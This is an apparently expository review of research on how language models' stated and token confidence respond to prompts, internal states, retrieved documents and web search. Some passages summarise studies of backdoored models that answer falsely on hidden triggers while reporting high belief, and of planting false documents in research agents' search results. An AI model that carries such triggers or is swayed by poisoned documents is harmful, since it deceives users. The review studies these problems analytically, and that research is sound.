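|---|---|---|
| Question, with "Answer:" at the end of the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The same, plus an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
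| Full instructions, including a request for a probability | 0.612 | 0.709 |
| Full instructions, with "Guess:" in place of "Answer:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Moving "Answer:" from one message to the other hardly mattered. The instruction to give a short guess tripled token confidence, probably because a bare question permits many kinds of reply. A model that is confident the answer is tin may begin "The metal with the lowest melting point is", so the single word "Tin" gets a low probability. Asking for only a short guess rules out most of the alternatives, which raises the probability of the string but provides no evidence that the answer is right.

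This explanation also fits the results for multiple-choice questions, where both prompts asked for a single letter. Changing the instructions altered the ECE of token confidence by at most 0.057 in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.148 on one set of questions and 0.343 on another, so a fixed format does not always solve the problem.

Rescaling cannot undo the effect, because the instruction also changed which answers ranked highest. After a bare question, an answer scores lower if the model tends to give it in a sentence, and the size of this penalty varies between answers. The instruction removed this variation, which improved the ranking.

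The effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Asking for a probability raised average token confidence by less than half a point when the reply began with "Answer:", but by 7 points when it began with "Guess:". Deleting a single part of a prompt can also give a misleading score, because the parts interact.

A prompt also gave higher token confidence to the answers it had produced than to other answers. The researchers collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction. After a bare question, the two sets had almost the same average token confidence, 0.149 and 0.157. Under the full instructions, the answers written with those instructions averaged 0.732 and the short-guess answers averaged 0.545. A model normally writes the words to which it assigns the highest probability at that point, so its own answer gets high confidence under the prompt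 that produced it.

These effects also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Anyone measuring how a user's remark affects token confidence therefore needs to keep the output instructions the same with and without the remark. A confidence threshold for acting on an answer also depends on the instructions, because token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after a bare question, and above it in all 20 under the full instructions.

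### Rewording an instruction

If a user writes "provide an answer to the question" instead of "answer the question", the model's confidence should stay the same. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten versions of this instruction with 11 models and several measures of confidence. They compared confidence only between versions that produced equivalent answers. They also sampled ten answers to one version and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent ones.

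| Measure | Typical variation across rewordings | Extra difference between unlike answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1–2 points | 3–7 points |
| Token confidence | 5–6 points | 17–20 points |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is true | 5–7 points | 18–25 points |

The ranges cover two of the four question sets, science questions and obscure facts. Stated confidence was the steadiest under rewording, but it also barely changed when the answer did. A model that gives 95% confidence for every question would pass the rewording test perfectly. Similarly, in a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a method based only on the question's difficulty, without using the answer, had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83.

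A small difference in confidence between unlike answers can be appropriate. Two different wrong answers may both deserve 10%, and the measure ignores correctness. But the supplied-answer tests compared right answers with wrong ones, and stated confidence separated those only weakly too.

Token confidence varied by only 5 or 6 points here, compared with 58 points in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. The two results are compatible because every version in Xia and colleagues' test demanded a brief answer with no explanation, so the rewordings didn't change the form the answer could take. The test shows that token confidence is fairly steady under small changes of wording, not that it stays steady when an instruction changes the kind of reply expected.

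### Instructions to sound certain

An instruction to be persuasive concerns style and should not change a model's estimate of what is true. To separate the two, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked for two ratings of each answer: belief (how likely it was to be correct) and commitment (how firmly the model could defend it if challenged). The system prompts asked for a correct or a false answer, in a plain or a persuasive style, and one also told the model to report the highest confidence it could justify.

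Requests for a false answer lowered reported belief more than commitment. In scenarios about ethical decisions, a plain request for a false answer cut Qwen3-32B's reported belief by 81 points. This drop is correct because the instruction makes the answer probably false. Instructions about style could raise commitment, but their effects on belief were smaller and less consistent.

The model might have reported low belief only because it had been told to answer wrongly. To check this, Asad and colleagues showed it the question and its answer in a new conversation without that instruction, and its reported belief stayed low. They caution that neither rating directly reveals an internal belief. The second rating is still better evidence of one, because the model gave it without the instruction.

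A single question such as "How confident are you?" could elicit either rating or a mixture of both. If a system prompt includes an instruction to sound authoritative, a higher answer to that question might mean only that the model would defend its claim more firmly. The difference matters because people who compared two deceptive responses said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons.

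Low reported belief also helped identify deceptive answers, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt asked for a falsehood and up to 0.89 when it did not. But training can break this link. The researchers tested models that others had trained to answer falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name or a morning timestamp. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. In those cases, the trigger changed both the answer and the stated confidence, so asking the model how sure it was would not have exposed the error.

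Instructions that encourage caution need a similar check, because Zong and colleagues' prompt urging humility improved calibration but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones.

### Layout, option order and worked examples

Early work on layout mostly measured answers and accuracy. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were common among the worked examples in its prompt or came near the end. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving the examples random labels hardly reduced accuracy, which suggests that models used them largely to learn the format and the range of possible answers.

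Worked examples can therefore change a model's confidence by teaching it something about the task, which can justify the change, or by making a certain form of answer more probable. The short-guess instruction shows how large the effect of form can be. A researcher could separate the two effects by keeping the examples' format and changing only whether their answers are right.

A problem's position in the prompt can also affect how accurately a model solves it. Rodionov and colleagues put two unrelated olympiad problems in one prompt, with each problem appearing once first and once second. Qwen3.5-27B solved 66.8% of problems when they came first and 58.0% when they came second, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved about 64% in both positions. If a model is less accurate on the second problem, its confidence there should be lower too, even though the order is irrelevant to the solution.

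The standard is simpler for multiple-choice options. Tin has the same melting point whether it is option A or option D, so the model's confidence in tin as the answer should be the same in all 24 orders of the four metals. Schuster and colleagues averaged over both orders of their tables because many models strongly prefer one position.

An experiment on the effect of a user's remark needs to keep the answer options in the same order with and without the remark, because order alone can change a model's confidence. Suppose a model gives the option "tin" 78% when it is listed first and 62% when it is listed last. If tin comes first in the bare question and last in the version with the remark, a researcher could record a 16-point drop that the remark did not cause. Repeating the pair of prompts in other orders shows whether the remark has the same effect wherever tin appears.

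## How confidence is computed inside the model

A user's remark might lower a model's stated confidence from 90% to 80% because the model becomes less confident in its answer, because it gives a different answer, or because it reports a lower number for the same level of confidence. These causes are hard to separate in experiments that vary only the prompt. With open models, researchers can also read and change the values the model computes while producing its output.

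### Reading and changing internal states

A language model processes text in layers. Gemma 3 27B has 62 of them. At every layer, each token has an internal state, a list of thousands of numbers. The state begins as the token's embedding, and each layer updates it. Attention brings information into a token's state from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. The model computes the probability of each possible next token from the last token's final state.

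A linear probe is a formula that predicts something, such as whether an answer is right, from a weighted sum of the numbers in one state. A successful probe proves that the state contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

Activation steering tests whether a pattern in the states can affect the output. Researchers average the states from high-confidence answers, subtract the average from low-confidence ones, and add the difference to a state in a new run:

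new state = old state + α × (average high-confidence state − average low-confidence state)

If pushing the model along this direction raises its stated confidence, the direction can influence that confidence. But the direction also contains anything else that differs between the two groups of answers, and a large push can disrupt the model's behaviour generally. A good experiment therefore makes the same kind of change at a neighbouring token as a control.

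Activation patching copies a state from one run into another. Typically, researchers scramble the answer, which disrupts the confidence rating, and then restore the original state of one token. If the rating recovers, that state carries enough information to drive it. To test whether the state is also necessary, they replace it with an average. If the rating doesn't change, the result is ambiguous, because other tokens may hold the same information.

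Attention blocking stops one token from attending to another. If the model's confidence rating changes, information was passing directly between those tokens. If the rating stays the same, the information may have passed at an earlier layer or through the tokens in between.

### A signal stored just after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* used all these methods to find out when a model works out its stated confidence. The main prompt contains a trivia question and Gemma 3 27B's own earlier answer, followed by a line break, the rating instructions and a final colon. The model then outputs one of ten labels. It might assess the answer only at the colon, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might assess the answer immediately and retrieve the result later. The model's state at the line break can distinguish these accounts because the line break comes before the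 rating instructions, so the state there can't depend on them.

The evidence favours early assessment. Steering the line break's state affected the rating most at layers 21 to 25, while steering the colon's state affected it most later, at layers 30 to 35. Steering the token right after the line break had no effect. The researchers built the steering direction only from correct answers, so it doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

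Scrambling the answer lowered confidence to the lowest label. Restoring the line break's state at layer 25 recovered 24% of the loss, while restoring the next token's state recovered none. Copying the line break's state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered confidence, even though the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The drop was larger than after a swap between two high-confidence questions. The state therefore carries information about confidence that transfers from one question to another.

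To trace the route, the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9 and blocked attention in 12 layers at a time.

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed, at most |
|---|---|
| Colon to question and answer | about 10% |
| Colon to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| Colon to line break | about 21% |
| Line break to answer | about 20% |

The line break drew on the answer at layers 22 to 28, and the colon drew on the line break at layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer had no more effect than the control. This is evidence against the colon reading them directly, but tokens between the line break and the colon could still assess the answer, and the longer prompt has more than a hundred such tokens. When the researchers blocked attention to the answer from every later token in that prompt, 70% of ratings changed.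 Restoring attention from the line break alone reduced this to 40%, so much of the information must take another route. The paper calls the stored signal the dominant pathway, not the only one.

Patching and swapping gave similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. But in Magistral, replacing the line break's state with an average had no effect, probably because the end of the written reasoning held the same information.

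The researchers also tested whether the confidence rating depends only on token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the mean and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variance in the rating. Adding the line break's state explained a further 38%. Changing the state of the token just before the answer, which produces the answer's first word, had no effect on the rating. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, not only how probable its tokens were.

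The extra information that affects a confidence rating may not be a judgement of the answer. A state with thousands of numbers also encodes the topic, the type of question and the wording, and any of these could affect the rating. The extra information also did not make the ratings better at finding mistakes. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

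### A circuit that responds to the model's own answer

The picture is less flattering in Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They took questions that two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, had answered wrongly. In the recorded conversation, they replaced each wrong answer with the true one and asked for a confidence figure from 0 to 99. They measured the model's preference for high figures:

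preference = average score of figures from 70 to 99 − average score of figures from 0 to 30

The scores are the raw values that a model converts into probabilities. The researchers used a gradient method related to Integrated Gradients to trace the preference for high figures to a small set of components in the middle and late layers. Qwen has 527,743 possible connections between components. Removing the 3,000 with the highest attributions eliminated 75% to 79% of the preference, and the result in Llama was similar. Within each model, the components were mostly the same for all three sets of questions.

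A control experiment on Qwen tested whether these components respond to truth. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Average change in preference |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

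All four replacements lowered confidence by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components raise confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true.

Weakening the ten most important components cut Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on one set of questions from 0.570 to 0.020. This shows that the components affect stated confidence, but not that the model became better at recognising its mistakes. Lowering every confidence figure would also reduce the ECE of a very overconfident model, and Platt scaling of the final figures brought ECE to 0.008. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

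### Whether both findings can hold

The two findings don't contradict each other, because a signal can contain a lot of information that token probabilities lack and still be a poor guide to the truth. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found a similar pattern in three open models on four datasets. Linear probes could read both accuracy and stated confidence from the models' internal states, but the directions for the two were at right angles, so moving a state along one doesn't change its position on the other. A model may therefore have a usable estimate of its accuracy that its stated confidence largely leaves out. Miao and Ungar improved calibration by using this internal estimate to steer the stated confidence.

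Some of the insensitivity to truth comes from how Zhao and colleagues chose their questions. They searched for the circuit only on questions where inserting the true answer had sharply lowered the model's confidence. On those questions the model presumably took the truth to be false, so it should have treated the true answer much like any other wrong one. They set aside the questions where the true answer raised confidence. A separate search on those found a different circuit, which shared none of its top ten components with the first.

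Selection doesn't explain "board game", though, because a model that checked whether an answer fits the question should have rejected it much more strongly than "politician" or "priest".

Model size may explain part of this. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B whether answers to trivia questions were correct. It accepted 98% of its own right answers and 68% of its own wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the wrong answers, the reported scores imply that it accepted about 31% of the most plausible ones and fewer than 1% of unrelated ones. So Gemma easily distinguished a "priest" from a "board game", although it gave yes-or-no verdicts here, not confidence figures. The models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in the earlier tests with supplied answers fell somewhere in between, since they rated absurd answers low but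 barely separated right answers from plausible wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar circuit in a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, but they ran the four replacements only on the 3-billion-parameter version. Running the replacements on Gemma 3 27B, with no questions set aside, would show how much of the disagreement comes from model size and how much from question selection.

A third possibility is that the stored signal mainly represents something other than truth, such as whether the model will commit to its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence before telling them that they could either submit the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token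 confidence predicted both about equally well. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the model's internal state just after the answer predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66.

Kumaran then removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence explained. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of its truth.

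However, a sincere but mistaken belief would produce the same results. A model that has learned a misconception will rate its wrong answer highly and submit it. Its stated confidence will then predict its choice but not whether the answer is correct, even if it is an honest estimate of the chance of being right. Removing token confidence doesn't rule this out, because a belief can be wrong in ways that token probabilities don't capture.

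### Acting on confidence

Other experiments tested whether confidence affects what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 four-option questions and was then given them again with abstaining as a fifth option. It abstained on 57% of them. A 10-point increase in its original token confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Question difficulty and subject matter were much weaker predictors of abstaining. Among the questions it did answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 69%.

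The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B by pushing its states towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence. By their analysis, 67% of the effect came from confidence shifting from abstaining to the real options, and 26% from a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

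This breakdown is less informative than it looks because the confidence that shifted includes the probability of the abstention option (option 5). A model that always outputs its most probable option abstains exactly when that option is the most probable. The steering direction also came from comparing questions by the gap between the best answer and abstaining, so it may partly be a direction for choosing option 5. Kumaran's later experiment avoids some of this problem by using a direction specific to stated confidence, taken from Gemma 4's states before the model had seen any abstention prompt. Steering along that direction still changed how often the model abstained.

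The stored signal also helps predict whether a model will reject its own wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues could predict which wrong answers Gemma 3 27B would reject with an AUROC of 0.958 from its state at the line break, compared with 0.715 from the best combination of its outputs. Token probabilities alone were no better than chance. Patching the line break's state into a run with a scrambled answer partly restored the model's ability to judge that answer, which suggests that the model also uses the signal to judge its answers.

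Predicting which mistakes the model could fix was harder. When it replaced a wrong answer, the model's state predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.614, though its outputs predicted this no better than chance. A second attempt raised overall accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

### Traces of documents and ambiguity

If a model's internal states reflect whether a document in its context is sound, its confidence could in principle take this into account. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave models trivia questions with a document that contained the right answer, a copy with a wrong answer in its place, or a document on another subject. Llama 3 8B answered 71% of the questions correctly with no document, 89% with the correct one, 36% with the altered one and 58% with the irrelevant one.

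The researchers scored each response from the inside:

internal score = similarity of the answer to the text the model attended to − λ × contribution of knowledge from training

The constant λ puts the two parts on the same scale. The paper then checked how often a measure was higher with the correct document than with one of the others. The table gives averages over four models.

| Measure | Correct above altered | Correct above irrelevant |
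|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after answering | 19.9% | 65.9% |
| Stated confidence, without answering | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Internal score | 79.2% | 84.3% |

Ties counted as failures, so a pair failed if a model's stated confidence was 95% with both documents. A result of 20%, though worse than a coin toss, therefore means that stated confidence was seldom higher with the correct document, not necessarily that it tended to be higher with the altered one.

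Equal confidence can also be reasonable, because a model that never learned who won a prize can't tell which of two otherwise identical documents someone has altered. The internal score probably reflects conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training, but the averages combine questions the models could answer without the document and questions they couldn't. At least for the questions a model could answer unaided, such a conflict is evidence, and the model's stated confidence should take it into account.

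Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a model's internal values whether an answer given without a document was right. For Llama 2 13B, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.51 for the model's stated confidence. For Llama 3 8B, the two were almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.78. The gap between the information in a model's internal values and its stated confidence therefore varies greatly, even among similar models.

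An ambiguous question should also lower confidence, because an answer may be right on one reading and wrong on another. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) compared models' internal states on ambiguous sentences with their states on clear rewrites. The average difference gave a direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity. Adding one of these directions to a model's state made the model more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, and the effect was slightly larger for sentences that were in fact ambiguous.

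However, the selectivity was weak, and steering can make the model call a clear question ambiguous. One question asked when "the current Dalai Lama" was born, and with the direction added, the model wrote that the phrase could be slightly ambiguous.

Steering improved calibration only sometimes. On AmbigQA, it reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B's token confidence from 0.543 to 0.458. Fine-tuning that discouraged changes outside the ambiguity directions reduced the error to 0.090, compared with 0.127 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.136 for the same method with random directions, so most of the gain came from fine-tuning itself. Nikas and colleagues describe any conclusion about whether models cleanly represent ambiguity as preliminary.

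### From a span to stated confidence

If a model assesses its answer as soon as it has written it, part of a prompt may affect stated confidence mainly by changing the answer. Suppose a model answers "tin" to the question alone and states 90% confidence. When the prompt also includes the remark "I think it's B", the model answers "lead" and states 80%. A researcher then removes the remark, puts "lead" after the question, asks the model to rate its confidence in that answer, and gets 75%.

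effect of the changed answer = 75 − 90 = −15 points

effect of the remark on confidence in "lead" = 80 − 75 = +5 points

Deleting the remark would show only the total, a drop of 10 points, and hide that the remark made the model more confident in the user's answer. The split can depend on the order of the steps, so the researcher should also get a rating for "tin" with the remark present.

The direct effect isn't always zero. In the experiment by Rodionov and colleagues, irrelevant text raised stated confidence even when the reasoning was identical. Earlier text could act on the line break, which can draw on everything before it, or on the later step where the model chooses a figure. Researchers could distinguish the two by patching. They would run the same question and answer with and without a user's remark, then copy the line break's state from the run with the remark into the run without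 it. If the rating changes, the stored signal already contained some of the remark's effect. If it doesn't, the remark probably acted through other tokens or at the final step.

None of these studies ran that test. The rating prompt in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* contained only the question, the answer and the instructions, so the study could not measure how a user's opinion, a named authority, a repeated sentence or a retrieved document affects the stored signal. The prompt also told the model that the answer was its own, which can raise confidence, and the researchers didn't vary this. They note that an instruction to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly" might change the stored signal or only the number the model reports, and leave the question open.

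Liu and colleagues found traces of a document's quality, and Nikas and colleagues found a direction related to ambiguity, but neither study tested whether what it found feeds into the signal that follows the answer. Removing the 1,000 weights made models less sycophantic, but it is also unknown whether those weights affect that signal or only the choice of answer.

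## Studies of search, retrieval and persuasive conversation

Most of the experiments so far added a short claim to a short prompt. People also use models to search the web, read long documents and argue over many turns. These settings include cues that a one-line claim lacks, such as the style of a page, but the measurements are coarser because researchers usually record what a model concluded and seldom how confident it was.

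### Choosing between real web pages

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) used Google to find pages on both sides of contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage that answered "yes" and one that answered "no", told it to use only those texts, and recorded which answer it chose. A passage's win rate is the share of its runs in which the model gives that passage's answer. For example, if a passage is paired with six opposing passages, each in both orders, and the model gives its answer in 9 of the 12 runs, its win rate is 75%.

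The study tested five models of the time, including GPT-4. For all but GPT-4, passages that closely matched the question had clearly higher win rates. Readability made no difference. The researchers then edited the passages and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" Adding scientific references or a more objective tone either had no effect or lowered the win rate, but adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised it substantially.

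That opening sentence is not evidence for either answer, so it should not have helped. Relevance is a good reason to read a page, but both pages already addressed the question. Relevance should count only when one page answers a slightly different question, as in one pair of passages about whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, which discussed two different sweeteners.

Wan and colleagues treat models' neglect of style as a difference from people, who find references and a neutral tone credible. However, a language model had added the references, so giving them no weight was right. The researchers also left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models had little information about who had published a page. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the win rate measures what persuaded the models but not whether it should have.

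When asked directly how convincing a passage was, the models gave ratings that barely correlated with its win rate. Schuster and colleagues found a similar but smaller mismatch with invented sources.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, used the same passages to test whether models acknowledge disagreement. They gave GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3 32B the conflicting passages for 100 questions and split the answers into single claims. Between 51% and 54% of the claims were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. A claim that mentioned both sides would normally have counted as supported, so the models often asserted one side without qualification. Prompts that asked for balance lowered this share by less than two percentage points, and the most insistent one raised it in Qwen3. Only about 15% of the passages relevant to a typical claim contradicted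 it, so the models did tend to follow the majority.

### False conclusions in research reports

A deep research agent is a program in which a language model plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, chose a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and had a language model write documents that supported it. The documents named institutions of high, medium or low authority and imitated research papers, blogs, news articles or social media posts. The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. They counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own.

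No report did so without the planted documents, but 54.7% did with one. The table shows the results with three documents, averaged over the six combinations of agent and model.

| Institution named | Style | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High authority | Research paper | 61.0% |
| Medium authority | Research paper | 57.7% |
| Low authority | Research paper | 46.2% |
| High authority | Blog | 53.0% |
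| High authority | News article | 44.0% |
| High authority | Social media post | 37.5% |

The agents followed a paper from an obscure institution more often than a post from a prestigious one. The effect of authority agrees with the source rankings that Schuster and colleagues found with invented facts, but they put every fact in a table, so style could not affect their results.

The effect of style seems to contradict Wan and colleagues, who found that added references did not help a page, but differences in study design could explain this. Wan and colleagues edited real pages and always supplied an opposing one, whereas Zhu and colleagues generated whole documents and left the agent to find any opposing ones. A document in the style of a paper probably also includes methods and figures that a post leaves out, so some of the effect may come from invented evidence rather than the format.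 Zhu and colleagues also used models about three years newer.

The planted documents were all false. The agents couldn't have known this in advance, but they could have checked. The researchers included a document only if five models with web search, including the three that ran the agents, all judged it misleading when asked to verify it. Because of this selection, the result doesn't measure how often models detect false pages in general, but it does show that the same models accepted claims during research that they could reject when asked to check them.

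**Timing.** The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived midway and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final write-up. A document is equally good evidence whenever it arrives, but the late ones were probably more persuasive because the agents could do no further searches that might contradict them.

A document's position in the search results made almost no difference to the adoption rate (66.2% near the top and 64.5% near the bottom). The researchers had assigned the positions, so the agents were right to ignore them. Extra documents also made little difference, with an adoption rate of 54.7% for one, 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five, even though five institutions that had reached a conclusion independently would be much stronger evidence than one. Adoption is a yes-or-no measure, so it can't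 show whether the extra documents made the agents more confident in a conclusion they had already accepted.

Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, was far more sensitive to authority than the open-source agents. It adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports with high-authority institutions, 46% with medium and 8% with low. The styles ranked in the same order as for the open-source agents, from 54% for papers to 28% for posts. Unlike those agents, Gemini adopted the conclusion more often when there were more documents, in 27% of reports with one and 54% with three. The researchers could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local sources, and Gemini may have treated them as material the user trusted.

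One defence added an instruction to treat information as unverified until an independent source confirmed it. Another had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim. In DeerFlow, adoption ranged from 60% to 76% without a defence, 37% to 57% with the instruction, 20% to 58% with the checker, and 15% to 62% with both. As in one-sided tests of sycophancy, an agent that rejected every surprising document, true or false, would score perfectly.

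### The format of a research paper as evidence

Readers have good reason to give a research paper more weight than a post. A paper normally takes data, time and specialist knowledge to write. Reviewers and editors reject some of the weakest work, and authors risk their reputations. Pages with these features are therefore more likely to be right, and a model can learn this from its training text.

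The format has this value only while it is harder to produce for false claims than for true ones. Suppose 30% of pages with the right answer to a question look like papers, compared with 10% of pages with a wrong answer. The format then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises confidence in a page's answer from 50% to 75%. If a language model can turn any claim into a convincing paper, the share among wrong pages may rise to 30%. The ratio is then 1, and the format should not affect confidence. If people who spread false claims use the format more than honest writers do, the share among wrong pages could reach 60%. The ratio would then be 0.5, and confidence should fall from 50% to 33%.

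A model trained mostly on text from before such imitation was easy will probably have learned the older, higher ratio. The same applies to the name of an institution, which anyone can type at the top of a page. The model can recover some of the lost information from features that are harder to fake, such as whether the institution lists the paper on its own website or whether other groups have repeated the result.

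### Conflicting and irrelevant passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step places documents in the context before the model answers. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, given passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and found average ECEs between 0.41 and 0.58. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) report similar overconfidence when the search step draws on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts.

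To find the cause, the NOVA researchers gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two other passages. Calibration worsened most when the extra passages contradicted the right one, though average stated confidence stayed about the same. Confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant, or were on the right topic but lacked the answer. Rodionov and colleagues also found that unrelated text raised a model's stated confidence in identical reasoning.

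Bayes' rule shows how far confidence should fall when passages conflict. Suppose a question has two options, a model starts with 75% confidence in the right one, and each passage is right 70% of the time. One passage supporting the right option raises the odds from 3:1 to 7:1, or 88% confidence. Two independent passages for the other option each multiply those odds by 3/7, which lowers them to 9:7, or 56% confidence, so a model that stays at 88% has ignored both.

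The researchers propose three rules for such cases. A model should ignore irrelevant passages, answer from its own knowledge when no passage helps, and do the same when passages contradict one another. In the example, the third rule is correct if the two opposing passages are copies of each other, because they then count as one and cancel the supporting passage, leaving confidence at 75%. The rule is wrong if they are independent, and it would also have a model disregard a reliable source because an unreliable one disagreed.

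NOVA is also a method for training models on the rules. A model reads three passages, judges whether each one can answer the question and whether together they point to one answer, and then gives its own answer and confidence. The researchers sampled many responses and kept about 2,000 in which the judgements were correct, the reasoning used the relevant rule, and the stated confidence was close to 100% for a right answer or 0% for a wrong one. They then fine-tuned each model on its own selected responses. The table shows averages over the four models and four sets of questions.

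| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Prompt that states the rules | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence, without the judgements | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| NOVA training | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Stating the rules in the prompt lowered overall confidence to a better level but did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. The prompt urging humility that Zong and colleagues tested had much the same effect. Training on confidence figures alone brought no improvement on average. Judging the passages first seems to have produced the improvement, although the researchers caution that better judgements may not be the only cause.

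Most of the misleading passages came from a language model, but calibration also improved on passages retrieved by an ordinary search tool. Average ECE on those passages fell from 0.49 to 0.30, which is still poor. The study did not include any larger models.

### Confidence after a web search

A model that runs its own searches also has to judge whether they succeeded. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, with and without tools. They measured its average stated confidence in its answers to questions it got wrong in every setting.

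| Task and tool | No tool | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, web-style search | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Multi-step factual questions, web-style search | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Competition mathematics (2024), running code | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| General mathematics problems, running code | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Xuan and colleagues conclude that search inflates confidence because its results are noisy, while code lowers it because a program gives definite feedback. An error message is good evidence that something went wrong, whereas a search nearly always returns a page that looks like an answer. But the experiment changed the type of question along with the tool. Confidence on the mathematics questions also started at 0.97, which left little room to rise.

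Some increase in confidence after a search is reasonable. Training the model to search raised its accuracy on the first set of factual questions from 15.5% to 43.1%, so its average confidence should have risen too, including on some answers that turned out to be wrong. But confidence of 0.95 in those wrong answers is far too high.

The researchers then trained search agents with a reward for calibration, where q is the stated confidence:

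reward for a right answer = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

reward for a wrong answer = −β₂q²

The reward is at least 1 for a right answer and at most 0 for a wrong one, so a model can't do well by answering wrongly with low confidence. If a model is right with probability p, its best choice is to state confidence q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)), which equals p only if β₁ and β₂ are equal. If β₁ is twice β₂, a model that is right half the time would do best by stating 67%. Training with calibration rewards lowered ECE by up to 68% compared with the baseline methods.

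*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested commercial models on 783 factual questions with their built-in web search off and on. In runs from August 2026, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 73.1% to 86.8%. The paper also reports that expected calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.17 in GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 in Sonnet 4.6, and attributes this to overconfidence.

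Overconfidence can't explain those figures. If GPT-5 had stated 100% confidence in every answer while being right 90.7% of the time, its ECE would have been only 0.093. Its reported Brier score with search, 0.29, is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. The accuracy figures also conflict. GPT-5 ran a search on 655 of the questions, and the paper counts 237 of those as right without search. Even if GPT-5 had been right on all 128 remaining questions, its accuracy without search would have been 47%, not the reported 75.5%. We therefore can't tell from this study whether web search makes leading models overconfident.

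### Persuasion over several turns

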